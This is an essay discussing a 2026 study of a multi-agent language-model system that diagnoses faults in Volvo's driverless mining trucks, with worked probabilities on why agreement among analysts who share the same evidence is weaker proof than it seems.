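Investigators can now give part of an inquiry to several copies of an AI model, each using a different method. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The system starts with a brief fault report and a recording of several gigabytes, which software condenses into a timeline. Separate sessions of the same language model then analyse the timeline. One builds a fault tree, working backwards from the symptom through the combinations of events that could produce it. Another works through a series of "why" questions and compares where the problem occurred with where it could have occurred but didn't. A third traces the program's code, and a fourth looks for recent changes that might have introduced the fault.

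If the person who filed the report suggested a cause, only a fifth analyst sees the suggestion. At the end, the system merges similar explanations and ranks an explanation higher when several analysts reached it.

The multi-agent system included the faulty file in its top three explanations for ten of twelve past incidents. A single agent with the same model and tools did so for eight. The difference could be luck, and the multi-agent system cost a median of $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. Seegers and colleagues didn't give the single agent an equal budget, so it might have done as well if they had run it several times.

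Individual cases show more clearly how separation can help. In one, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and the reporter blamed the speed control. The single agent followed that theory and missed the fault. The truck had briefly gone slightly too fast, which switched off its search for dangerous drops. Only the fault-tree analyst, which hadn't seen the reporter's theory, worked this out, and because no other analyst agreed, the system ranked the right answer third. In another case, the only analyst to find the defect was the one that had seen the reporter's suggestion, so hiding it from every analyst would also have been a mistake.

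Two engineers from the team responsible for the software rated the explanations against the known repairs. Although they used the same written scale, one accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine cases and the other in only four. Seegers and colleagues traced nine accepted explanations to their sources, and eight came from two or more analysts. This seems to give some support to counting agreement among analysts, but the evidence would be stronger with a comparison to the share of rejected explanations that also came from several analysts.

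Agreement between analysts is strong evidence of an incident's cause only if they would have made different mistakes. Suppose each analyst names the true cause in 60% of incidents, one tempting false cause in 20%, and a cause that nobody else names in the rest. If their errors are independent, two analysts will both name the true cause in 36% of incidents and the tempting false one in 4%. When they agree, they are therefore right 90% of the time.

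Now suppose the analysts all read the same timeline, and in a fifth of incidents it omits the crucial signal, so they all choose the same tempting but wrong cause. In the other incidents, each analyst finds the true cause 75% of the time and otherwise names a cause that no one else names. Each analyst is as accurate as before, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

| How often unanimous analysts are right | Two analysts | Three analysts |
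|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90% | 96% |
| Shared timeline with gaps | 69% | 63% |

When analysts work from the shared timeline, adding a third makes a unanimous finding less trustworthy, because analysts misled by the same gap always agree, while analysts with good evidence sometimes differ by chance.

The Volvo system's software looks for unusual events, so the timeline can leave out a message that never arrived. The analysts can search the recording for more, but they all start from the same summary, background notes and model. Even models from different companies tend to share errors. Using different techniques removes only some of that overlap. Similarly, the two Swedish reports on the hospital death agreed partly because the later investigators had read the earlier report.

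Agreement among the analysts would be stronger evidence if some of them worked from the raw recording, or used another company's model, before seeing anyone else's conclusion. Seegers and colleagues could also measure what the different techniques contribute by running the fault-tree analyst twice on incidents with known causes and counting how often both runs reach the same wrong answer. If the fault-tree and code analysts share wrong answers just as often, their agreement deserves no more weight than agreement between two runs of the same analyst.
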